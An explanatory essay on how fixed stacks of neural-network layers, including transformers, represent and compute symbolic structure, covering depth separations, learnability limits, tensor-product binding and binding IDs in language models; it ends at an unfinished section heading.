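# Neural networks as layered vector transformations: how a fixed order of computation limits symbolic reasoning

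## Layers, vectors and what it means for the order to be fixed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, and returns another. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Images, sounds and text must be converted into vectors before a network can process them. A greyscale photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, for instance, becomes a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

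The network computes in stages called layers, each of which is a function that turns vectors into new vectors. In the simplest kind of layer, every output number comes from a unit that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without this nonlinear step, two layers in a row would amount to one linear layer. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began, and they attribute the recent successes to scale, better training procedures and new architectures.

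Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is whatever comes next. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers, from first to last, and the network's depth is the number of layers that run one after another in that pass.

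### Inside a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the transformer as the architecture behind "essentially all" large language models and defines it formally in about two pages. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then takes in the whole sequence of vectors, one per token, and outputs a sequence of the same length.

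A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector x, the layer computes three others by multiplying x with matrices of weights: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query of token i and the key of token j gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_key)

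Token i then receives the sum of all the value vectors v_j, each multiplied by its share α_ij. In "Mary lost her keys, so she", if "she" gave a high share to "Mary", information about Mary would be added to the vector at "she". Models that generate text set the shares of later tokens to zero, so information only moves forward through the text. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

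The other part is a small network made of two weight matrices with a ReLU between them. It processes each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between tokens.

Attention and the network each add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a layer computes y = x + attention(x) and then y + network(y). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Layer 40 can therefore directly use what layer 3 computed. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many intermediate results.

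If f_1 stands for the first layer, f_2 for the second and so on up to f_L, the stack as a whole is

f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1

where the sign ∘ means "applied after". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 96 layers, so L was 96. A last step turns the final vector into a choice of next token. The model appends that token to the text and starts another forward pass, with the same f_1 to f_L.

### A program for comparison

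Here is a short program that takes a whole number x and counts how many steps a simple rule needs to bring it down to 1.

```
steps = 0
while x is not 1:
    if x is even:
        x = x / 2
    else:
        x = 3 * x + 1
    steps = steps + 1
```

The program has a variable, x, whose name stays the same while its value changes, a branch that picks one of two operations based on the current value, and a loop that runs until a condition holds. The same code runs the loop 8 times when x starts at 6 and 111 times when x starts at 27.

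Programs of this kind are the standard example of symbol manipulation. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus breaks this down into four parts: variables, instances (the particular values), bindings that tie a variable to an instance, and operations over variables. Marcus adds that a programmer defines an operation such as "divide x by 2" once, for every x, independently of any data. A network has to learn its operations from examples, and nothing guarantees that they will hold for values far from those examples.

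### What the architecture fixes, and what it leaves to the input

"Fixed order" covers three restrictions, and a designer could lift any one of them and keep the others.

One concerns how many steps run. L is a constant, so the numbers 6 and 27 get the same number of layers. A 96-layer network that carried out one turn of the loop per layer would run out of layers before it finished with 27, though it might find a shortcut or have memorised the answer. Building deeper models has moved this limit only a little. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, computed the longest chain of dependent operations in a range of models with public weights. This length follows the layer count closely, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years. GPT-6 Astra may already depart from the pattern. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts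 alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that it runs some of its layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The architecture also fixes which weights run at which step. Layer 20's weights run only at step 20. In the program, the halving line is available on every turn of the loop. If training has put a halving operation into layer 20 of a transformer, the transformer can't use it at step 5, and can't repeat it at step 21 unless layer 21 has a copy. Training has to produce each copy separately, from examples that happen to need halving at that layer.

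Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that a transformer layer can use only the results of lower layers, even for earlier tokens whose processing is finished. Layer 10, processing the second sentence of a text, cannot use what layer 60 computed about the first. Within a forward pass, no part of the network receives its own output. This makes it awkward to store a variable that changes often, because each update moves its current value up at least one layer, and no further update is possible after the top layer.

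Fan and colleagues tested this with random programs of 100 statements: assignments, increments and decrements, conditionals such as "if x is 4, add 1 to y", and print commands. With three variables, a 4-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy, while a modified version, in which every layer could draw on a blend of all layers' results for earlier tokens, reached 99.1%. With five variables, the scores were 37.5% and 92.6%. The modification lifts all three restrictions at once: information flows back down, the same weights are applied to their own earlier results, and the number of successive steps grows with the length of the input. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of these changes improved accuracy. Doubling the standard transformer to 8 layers raised its accuracy to 47.4% with three variables but lowered it to 29.1% with five.

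The order of the layers is fixed, but the attention shares α_ij vary with the input text, so information can take different routes between tokens. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to memory addressing in a computer, where the content of one location determines which other location the computer reads. In their view, this lets transformers recombine knowledge dynamically, a key property of symbolic systems.

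The input also decides which units are active, and that is enough for a branch. Suppose an earlier layer has set a number s to 1 if x is even and to 0 if x is odd, and suppose no value in the calculation exceeds some bound M. Then

ReLU(x/2 − M(1 − s)) + ReLU(3x + 1 − M·s)

equals x/2 when x is even and 3x + 1 when x is odd, because the large subtraction pushes the unwanted term below zero. A single per-token network can compute this and subtract the old x from the stream. Unlike the program, it calculates both alternatives every time and blanks out one of them, but the outcome is the same. Looking up a variable and choosing between two operations thus both have a counterpart inside a forward pass. The open-ended loop has none.

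### Chollet's claim

In his May 2017 post *The limitations of deep learning* on the Keras blog, François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, compared a deep network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper. The crumpled sheet is the input data, each hand movement is a layer, and the full sequence of movements flattens the sheet until the categories are separated. Each movement has to be smooth and continuous because gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, depends on calculating how a small change in a weight changes the result. Chollet thus described a deep learning model as a chain of continuous geometric transformations from one vector space to another. He wrote that such a chain can be regarded as a kind of program, but that "most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models".

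A companion essay, the Keras blog's *The future of deep learning*, lists what these networks lack: "if" branches, "while" statements, the creation of variables, sorting operators, lists and other data structures. Chollet considers recurrent networks, an older design that applies the same transformation to each item of a sequence in turn, slightly less limited because they are geometric transformations inside a "for" loop. However, a human engineer wrote the loop, and the network can't change it.

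In his best-known illustration, Chollet claimed that no amount of data would let anyone train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the code for it. Language models now do this routinely, so the prediction was wrong. Their success doesn't refute his argument about chains of layers, because a model that writes a program makes a new forward pass for every token and can use what it has already written. Testing the argument requires examining what a model can do in a single pass.

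Chollet wrote that for most tasks, either no network of practical size solves the task, or one exists but may not be learnable. These are separate claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is about expressiveness, meaning the set of functions that some setting of a network's weights can compute, whether or not training finds that setting. Mathematicians can settle such questions by proof. The second is about learnability, meaning whether training on realistic data finds weights that compute the function. The evidence for this has to come mostly from experiments, and a negative result always leaves open the possibility that a better training method would work.

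The five-variable test by Fan and colleagues shows how easily a poor score can be mistaken for a lack of expressiveness. An 8-layer transformer scored 29.1%, while a 4-layer one of the same width scored 37.5%. The 8-layer model can compute anything the 4-layer one can, since four of its layers need only add zero to the residual stream. A lack of expressiveness therefore can't explain its lower score, whatever keeps both models far from a perfect one.

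Continuity, the part of the argument that Chollet stresses most, probably limits networks less than it seems to. Text consists of tokens from a finite list, so the possible inputs up to a given length are finitely many separate points in space, and a continuous function can match any outputs assigned to them. Chollet says something close to this in the current edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), where he accepts that discrete programs can be embedded in continuous manifolds, much as a polynomial can be fitted through any set of points, given enough coefficients. The remaining question is how deep and large the network must be. Continuity may still make a function harder to learn, because a function that has to jump between neighbouring points is steep, and steep functions are hard to find by small adjustments.

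Otherwise the textbook repeats the 2017 argument almost word for word, except that it now calls the model a "static chain" of simple, continuous geometric transformations, which is a good fit for perception and a very poor one for step-by-step discrete logic. Chollet's examples are adding and sorting. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of written sums becomes very accurate but never exact, and he says large language models that don't run code are about 70% accurate on digit addition. A network that sorts five numbers takes a massive amount of data to train, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs complete retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of Python sort a list of any length. He concedes that with the right architecture the five-number case is "not impossible". Both examples are therefore about what training finds. The chapter offers no example of the stronger claim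 that, for most programs, no equivalent network of reasonable size exists.

*Deep Learning with Python* also bases part of its argument on ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzle tests in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It reports that between 2019 and 2025, base language models grew roughly 50,000-fold but only went from 0% to about 10% on the first version, and that even OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored no higher than the low double digits on the second at a reasonable cost. Those figures are out of date, as ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the third in November 2026. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet called progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for human-level AI.

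How much this counts against the static chain is less clear. The textbook credits the first big jump in scores, in late 2024, to systems that search or keep learning while they work on a puzzle. The standard set-up in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model select which notes to carry forward. High scores under those conditions come from many forward passes with written results in between, so they are weak evidence of what f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1 can do when it runs once.

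## Why stacking layers makes networks expressive

The best-known result on expressiveness concerns a network with hardly any stack at all. A hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, each of which adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum before applying the nonlinear function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the m results:

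F(x) = a_1·σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m·σ(w_m·x + b_m)

In 1989 George Cybenko proved one of the first versions of this result, the universal approximation theorem. Let f be any continuous function of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let σ be a continuous function that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Then for every error ε > 0, some number of units m and some setting of the weights give |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every input x. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, also give the exact condition that Moshe Leshno and colleagues published in 1993, which is that a continuous σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it works. If σ were a cubic polynomial, the output would be a polynomial of degree at most 3, however many units the layer had.

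The theorem puts no limit on m. A simple construction for functions of one number shows why m can be large. The hidden layer approximates f with a staircase, using one unit per step. If the slope of f never exceeds C, then C/ε steps are enough to keep the error within ε. For an error of 0.01, a maximum slope of 1 requires 100 units in this construction, and a maximum slope of 1,000 requires 100,000. For d inputs, a similar construction with two hidden layers divides the input space into cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d units. For a photograph of 784 pixels, even a grid that only cuts each pixel's range in half has 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. Some functions need far fewer units. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that for functions with limited high-frequency content, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/m, whatever the number of inputs.

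The theorem also doesn't cover training. Cybenko's proof assumes that networks can't approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it neither produces the weights nor shows that gradient descent would reach them. Some theories pair an approximation guarantee with an explicit training procedure, but *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as preliminary and typically limited to shallow networks and simple data.

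### The tent map

Since one hidden layer is enough in principle, the mathematical case for adding more rests on size. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, made that case with a function shaped like a tent:

T(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2. Past 1/2, the second term makes T(x) fall, reaching 0 at x = 1. A layer with two units computes both ReLUs, and the next layer can do the subtraction in its weighted sums.

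A second copy of T can take the output of the first as its input. As x moves over the first half of the interval, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x moves over the second half, T(x) falls back to 0, and the second copy produces another tent. The two tents have four straight pieces in total. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2^k pieces. Ten layers of two units, 20 units in all, produce 1,024 pieces.

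A single hidden layer has to build the same zigzag by adding up the outputs of its units. Each ReLU unit contributes one kink, at the point where its sum crosses zero, so m units give at most m kinks and m + 1 pieces. The layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce 1,024 pieces. With k = 20, the deep network uses 40 units, while the single layer needs more than a million.

Telgarsky's proof generalizes this. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, but feeding one into the other can give p·q, because each piece of the inner function can take values in every piece of the outer function's domain. Extra units in a layer add more functions together, while extra layers compose them, so a network with l layers of m ReLU units each has at most (2m)^l pieces. This bound grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

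The zigzag can also test whether a number is even or odd, which the halve-or-triple program needs to do on every turn of its loop. If the input is i/1024, where i is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, the output after ten layers is 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd. For numbers below 8, three layers are enough. The number 5 goes in as 5/8 and becomes 3/4, then 1/2, then 1, so it is odd. The number 6 goes in as 6/8 and becomes 2/4, then 2/2, then 0, so it is even. Each layer halves the denominator and keeps an odd numerator odd and an even one even, so the next layer has a smaller range of numbers to handle. A single hidden layer has to handle all 1,024 cases in parallel.

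A shallow network can't approximate the function well either. Telgarsky proved that on n evenly spaced points with alternating labels, any function with t straight pieces gets at least (n − 4t)/(3n) of them wrong. For the 1,024 numbers, a network with 100 units in one hidden layer gets at least 20% wrong. At 2^43 points, a network with two layers of half a million units each gets at least a sixth wrong. A deep network with 86 layers of two units each gets every point right. It uses two layers per tent because Telgarsky adds a second one to cut the function off outside the interval.

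*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result beyond very shallow networks. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output no ReLU network with k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64. When k is 30, the deeper network has about 54,000 layers and 81,000 units, while the shallower one has 30 layers and about a billion units. Because the theorem compares networks of very different depths, it doesn't show that adding one layer to a 96-layer network would help much.

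All the tents in the stack are identical. Telgarsky notes that a recurrent network with three distinct units, run k times, computes the same function as k stacked tents. The deep network is in effect this loop unrolled, so handling numbers up to 2,047 requires an eleventh layer.

### Counting linear regions

With more than one input, the counterpart of a straight piece is a linear region: a connected part of the input space on which the network's output is a linear function of the input. Counting these regions gives a rough measure of how flexible a network is. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, compare two bounds. One hidden layer of m ReLU units with d inputs can produce at most

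C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. With L layers of n units each, where n is at least d, some setting of the weights reaches at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) · [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Take two inputs and 50 units. In a single layer, the units give at most 1,276 regions. In five layers of ten, they can give at least 21,875,000. The deep network has more connections, so one could object that the comparison is unfair, but counting weights and biases changes little. The deep network has 481 of them, and a shallow network with 481 has 120 units and at most 7,261 regions.

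Montúfar and colleagues explain the gap by comparing layers to folds. A layer can compute the absolute values of two coordinates, which folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of one another. Any boundary that a later layer draws in the folded plane then appears in all four quadrants of the original. Each additional fold multiplies the number of copies.

The regions are copies, though, and the network can't shape each one separately. It has only 481 adjustable numbers for more than 21 million regions, so most of the regions are determined by the others. Telgarsky shows the effect of this limit using points with random labels. For any network layout with p adjustable numbers and l layers, once the number of points exceeds p·l² times a logarithmic factor, every setting of the weights gets at least a quarter of the points wrong for nearly every random labelling. Depth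 therefore reduces the number of units needed for functions with a repeating or nested structure, but helps little with an arbitrary table of answers.

### Does continuity rule out discrete rules?

The even-or-odd rule is a good test of Chollet's objection about continuity because no rule on whole numbers switches its answer more often. T is continuous, and so is T composed ten times, yet the composition gives the right answer for all 1,024 numbers. It gives 1/2 at the point that would represent 5.5, but this doesn't matter because 5.5 is not a whole number.

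A similar construction works for any rule on finitely many inputs. If the inputs are n separate points on a line, joining the outputs of neighbouring points with straight segments gives a continuous function, which one hidden layer of n − 1 ReLU units computes exactly. If the points have many dimensions, there is always a direction along which they all have different positions, and the network can use that position as its single number. But this construction is a lookup table with about one unit per input, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. Whether a network of practical size can follow the rule depends on whether the rule has a structure that layers can use.

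If the inputs vary continuously, as sounds and light levels do, the output has to pass through intermediate values wherever two categories meet. Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can match a rule that sorts inputs into finitely many categories everywhere except in this transition zone, whose volume can be made arbitrarily small.

Continuity strictly limits what very narrow networks can do. Stretching and bending can't separate two linked rings in three dimensions. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) uses linked shapes of this kind to prove that networks with only d units per layer can't approximate every continuous function of d inputs, however deep they are. Adding one more unit per layer removes this limit for ReLU networks, according to a result that Mukherjee and Talukdar report, just as adding a fourth dimension makes it possible to separate the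 rings.

Steepness is a more serious drawback. T composed k times has a slope of 2^k or −2^k everywhere, so for k = 10 a change of about 0.001 in the input can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) examines how much of the advantage of depth remains when networks are compared by the size of their weights instead of their number of units. For ReLU networks, its measure amounts to multiplying the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. No weight in the tent network is larger than 4, but the products compound from layer to layer. For any network that computes T composed k times, whatever its depth, the measure is at least (2^k − 1)·2^k, which is over a million for k = 10. For any function of one variable, the lowest value achievable with one hidden layer is at most twice the lowest achievable with a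 deep network. The folding depends entirely on this amplification. If the tent were half as high, its output would never pass 1/2, so the next copy would only use its rising side, and composing any number of copies would still produce a single tent.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. The number of units determines how much computation a forward pass takes, and 20 is still far fewer than 1,023. Large products of weights matter more for learning, because they make the output extremely sensitive to small errors. They also make Telgarsky's function a poor model of everyday tasks. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, point out that the proven gaps between deep and shallow ReLU networks either involve only two or three layers or rely on extremely steep functions like this one. Proving such a gap for gentler functions and four or more layers would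 face long-standing barriers in circuit complexity.

How steep a function has to be also depends on how the input is represented. If the network received the ten binary digits of i as separate inputs, it could compute the answer from the last one with a slope of 1. In a language model, the vectors of different tokens can likewise be far apart, so a rule about tokens may not need steep slopes.

Training scores don't show how a network will classify inputs left out of training. Suppose a network has seen the correct odd-or-even label for every number from 0 to 1,023 except 500, and fills the gap with a straight line between 499 and 501. It will then classify 500 as odd. Another network could have one more fold there and get 500 right, with an identical training score. Chollet writes on the Keras blog that deep learning needs a dense sampling of the inputs to work. For this rule, 1,023 of the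 1,024 possible inputs are not dense enough, unless something in the network or its training favours the repeating pattern over the straight line.

### Functions that exist but that training doesn't find

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't prove that training will find the compact deep solution. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) prove that gradient descent from standard starting weights can't learn the tent function in any reasonable number of steps, even in a deep network that could represent it exactly.

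Gradient descent cannot make progress on a target that swings rapidly between high and low, because the gradient starts out almost zero for every weight. At the start of training, adjusting a weight changes the network's output by an amount that varies gently from one input to the next. The gradient measures how well this change lines up with the target, and the target's rapid ups and downs cancel out. Malach and colleagues use this to show more generally that gradient descent on a deep network cannot make progress on a function unless some three-layer network of manageable size could do slightly better than a trivial guess.

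Depth can still help in training when the goal is more than a slight improvement. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments on a rule that outputs 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. Networks of depth 3 learned the rule better than networks of depth 2, even when the shallower ones had many more weights.

Gradient descent can also fail on functions that, unlike the tent function, need neither depth nor steep slopes. One example is parity. Its input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1, and its output is the product of the entries in some subset S, which shows whether the number of −1s in S is even. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer with |S| + 1 ReLU units and modest weights computes parity exactly, so 31 units are enough for a subset of 30 entries. They then prove that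 gradient descent with a little random noise, started from ordinary random weights, needs a number of steps exponential in |S| to make meaningful progress. Flipping one entry in S always reverses the parity but rarely changes whether a unit with random weights is active. The parity is therefore almost uncorrelated with the unit's activity, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the weights drift at random. The constants in the proof are loose, and with typical settings the guarantee only begins at subsets of several hundred entries, but they note that in practice training already fails at moderate sizes.

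The examples contain enough information to recover S. Shoshani and Shamir point out that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can do this with a number of examples proportional to d. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reports that an ordinary network learned the parity labels of its training images but did no better than random guessing on new images.

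Changing the training data can make an unlearnable function learnable. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of k steps, each of which combines a lookup in a table given in the input with a lookup in a hidden table that the network must learn. If k is a power of two, a transformer whose tokens can all attend to one another needs only log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer works out single steps from every possible starting point, the second joins them into chains of two, the third into chains of four, and so on, so eight steps take four layers. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, any learner in a broad class used as a standard model of gradient descent needs a number of examples or computing steps exponential in k. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent succeeds with a number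 of examples only polynomial in k when the training data also include chains of 1, 2, 4 and more steps, either in order of difficulty or mixed together. A transformer that fails on long chains may therefore have enough layers and lack only shorter training examples.

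## How vectors can hold symbols and variables

The networks in the previous section computed functions of numbers, but to represent a sentence, a vector must also capture its structure. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words, so a vector that only records which words occur is the same for both. It leaves out the binding of words to roles, in this case who loves whom.

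### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, whose supporters then called themselves connectionists, could not explain why anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that people build thoughts, like sentences, out of parts. The two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts, so a mind that can form one can form the other.

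A network of the time might have represented "John loves Mary" by activating three units, labelled John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Nothing connects the John-agent unit with a separate John-patient unit, so the network could represent John loving people without being able to represent anyone loving John. It also couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both activate the same six units. A designer could add units for more specific roles, such as being the one who hates Sally, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that this would take roughly as many units as the language has sentences.

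They accepted that engineers could build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of network units and run a symbol system on it. But they held that the symbols would then explain the thinking, while the network would explain only the hardware. Connectionists therefore had to either implement symbols in their networks or leave systematicity unexplained.

The dilemma concerns theories of the human mind. If the goal is only to build a machine that reasons, implementing symbols would be a success. But the requirement behind the argument applies to any network, which should represent John the same way in every role while keeping track of which role he has.

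Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a Turing machine can get a longer tape without any change to its program, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units and connections. Transformers partly avoid this problem. A longer text adds token vectors, and the same weights process all of them, but the number of layers stays the same.

### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) offered a way to meet the requirement. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Each role is a vector r, and its filler is a vector f. The network binds them by multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives the tensor product f⊗r, a table with f_i·r_j in row i and column j. To store several bindings, the network adds their tables.

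Suppose John is (3, 1), Mary is (1, 2), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). "John loves Mary" then becomes the sum on the right:

```
John⊗agent      Mary⊗patient      sum
  3   3            1  -1          4   2
  1   1            2  -2          3  -1
```

Multiplying the sum by the agent vector recovers the agent. The first row gives 4·1 + 2·1 = 6 and the second gives 3·1 − 1·1 = 2. Dividing (6, 2) by 2, the dot product of the agent vector with itself, gives (3, 1), which is John. Mary doesn't affect the result because the two role vectors are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. Multiplying by the patient vector instead gives (2, 4), or (1, 2) after dividing by 2, which is Mary.

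The reversed sentence, Mary⊗agent + John⊗patient, has the rows 4, −2 and 3, 1. The first column is John plus Mary in both sentences. The second column encodes who loves whom, because it is John minus Mary in one sentence and Mary minus John in the other.

The verb would need a third role, and role vectors would then need at least three entries, because a plane has only two directions at right angles to each other. Smolensky notes that in general n linearly independent patterns (none is a weighted sum of the others) require at least n units.

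A table can itself fill a role. For example, a network can multiply the table for "John loves Mary" by a vector for "first clause", and the table for "Bill hates Sally" by a vector for "second clause". This keeps the clauses apart without special units for each combination, but nesting makes the tables large. With 100 entries per filler and 10 per role, a simple binding takes 1,000 numbers, and each level of nesting multiplies that by 10.

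Smolensky expected a symbolic computer built from network parts to be just as brittle as other symbolic systems, so he did not want to build one. He treated removing the first item of a list as a mathematical relation between two patterns of activity, whereas in a symbolic program it is an event that takes time. A chain of such operations can be combined into one. For example, extracting the second clause is one matrix multiplication, and extracting the agent of a clause is another. Because there is no nonlinear step between them, the two matrices can be combined into one that extracts the agent of the second clause in a single step.

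*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) argues that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the word "Mary" is literally a part of the sentence "John loves Mary", whereas no entry in the table above belongs to Mary alone. This makes little difference to what a network can compute, because one multiplication recovers the vector for Mary for any later layer to use. A more serious objection is that nothing forces a network to use tensor products, so it could just as well learn about John as an agent and never as a patient. This objection is correct, so a given network's systematicity depends on its training.

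### Vectors of a fixed size

Tables that grow with every level of nesting soon become too large for a residual stream of fixed width. Vector symbolic architectures are methods that represent words, roles and whole structures as vectors of the same length d. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) explains that adding vectors is not enough, because the sum loses their grouping. For example, (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d).

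These methods therefore combine addition, called superposition, with binding and permutation. Binding merges two vectors into one that resembles neither, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry. Permutation rearranges a vector's entries in a fixed way, for instance by shifting them all by one place. According to *Hyperseed* (2021), permutation is commonly used to represent order. For example, if ρ is the shift, John + ρ(Mary) differs from Mary + ρ(John).

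If all entries are +1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing. The operation that binds a pair can therefore also take it apart, as *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) describes. With × for entry-by-entry multiplication, "John loves Mary" becomes

s = agent × John + patient × Mary

and multiplying by the agent vector gives

agent × s = John + agent × patient × Mary

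The last term looks like a random vector, so the result is a noisy copy of John. The system compares this copy with a stored list of clean vectors and picks the most similar one.

This works because random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles. If two vectors each have d random entries of +1 or −1 and are scaled to length 1, their dot product is a sum of d terms, each of size 1/d and with a random sign. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum typically has size √d/d = 1/√d. For d = 10 this is 0.32. For d = 4,096, a common width for language models, it is 0.016. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 vectors at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Among 50,000 random vectors in this space there are 1.25 billion pairs, and most likely none has a dot product larger than 0.1.

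Noise grows with the number of stored pairs. If s contains n pairs, a lookup returns the right item plus n − 1 unwanted terms. When the result is compared with the correct clean vector, the right item contributes 1 and each unwanted term contributes about 1/√d with a random sign, so the total noise is about √((n − 1)/d). For d = 4,096, that is 0.05 with 10 pairs, 0.16 with 100 and 0.5 with 1,000.

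Wrong candidates' scores are about as large as this noise, and the highest of 50,000 such scores is usually a little over four times the typical one. With 100 pairs, the best wrong candidate therefore scores around 0.65, and the right one usually still scores higher. With 1,000 pairs, the best wrong candidate scores around 2, and the lookup fails.

These figures assume random vectors, and training can arrange vectors better or worse than chance. A transformer can also avoid much of the crowding because it has a separate vector for every token and doesn't have to store a whole text in one.

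### Binding labels in trained language models

A language model learns its binding method during training, so researchers have to find out what that method is. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

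Feng and Steinhardt hypothesized that the model adds one label to the vectors at "Alice" and "France" and a different label to those at "Bob" and "Thailand". They call these labels binding IDs. To answer the question, the model would find the country whose label matches Bob's. They first replaced the vectors at one country's name with vectors from another text, and the model answered as if the original text had named the new country. Next, they changed the position signals as if the two countries had swapped places. This had little effect, so the model was not just pairing each name with the nearest country.

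In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the labels. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the vectors at one country and subtracted it from those at the other. Measured against the original text, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping the labels of the two people had the same effect. When they swapped the labels of both the countries and the people, the labels matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same size instead left accuracy at 97% or more.

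The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated elsewhere. Accuracy was 88% with labels from the same task, 80% with labels from a task about fruit, 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes and 47% with labels from short biographies. Without labels, it was 30%, which is about chance. A name's vector thus stays the same whichever pair the name belongs to, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires. Although sums lose grouping, addition is enough here because each sum contains one word and one label and has its own place in the text.

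Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and swapping them worked more reliably in larger models. They also found a question-answering task that the model handled with a different form of binding.

Two or three pairs are an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that models can reliably find an item by its place among the pairs near the beginning and end of a text, but not in the middle. They compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds the item through its partner, and a reflexive one, which points to the item itself.

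### Rules that apply to any word

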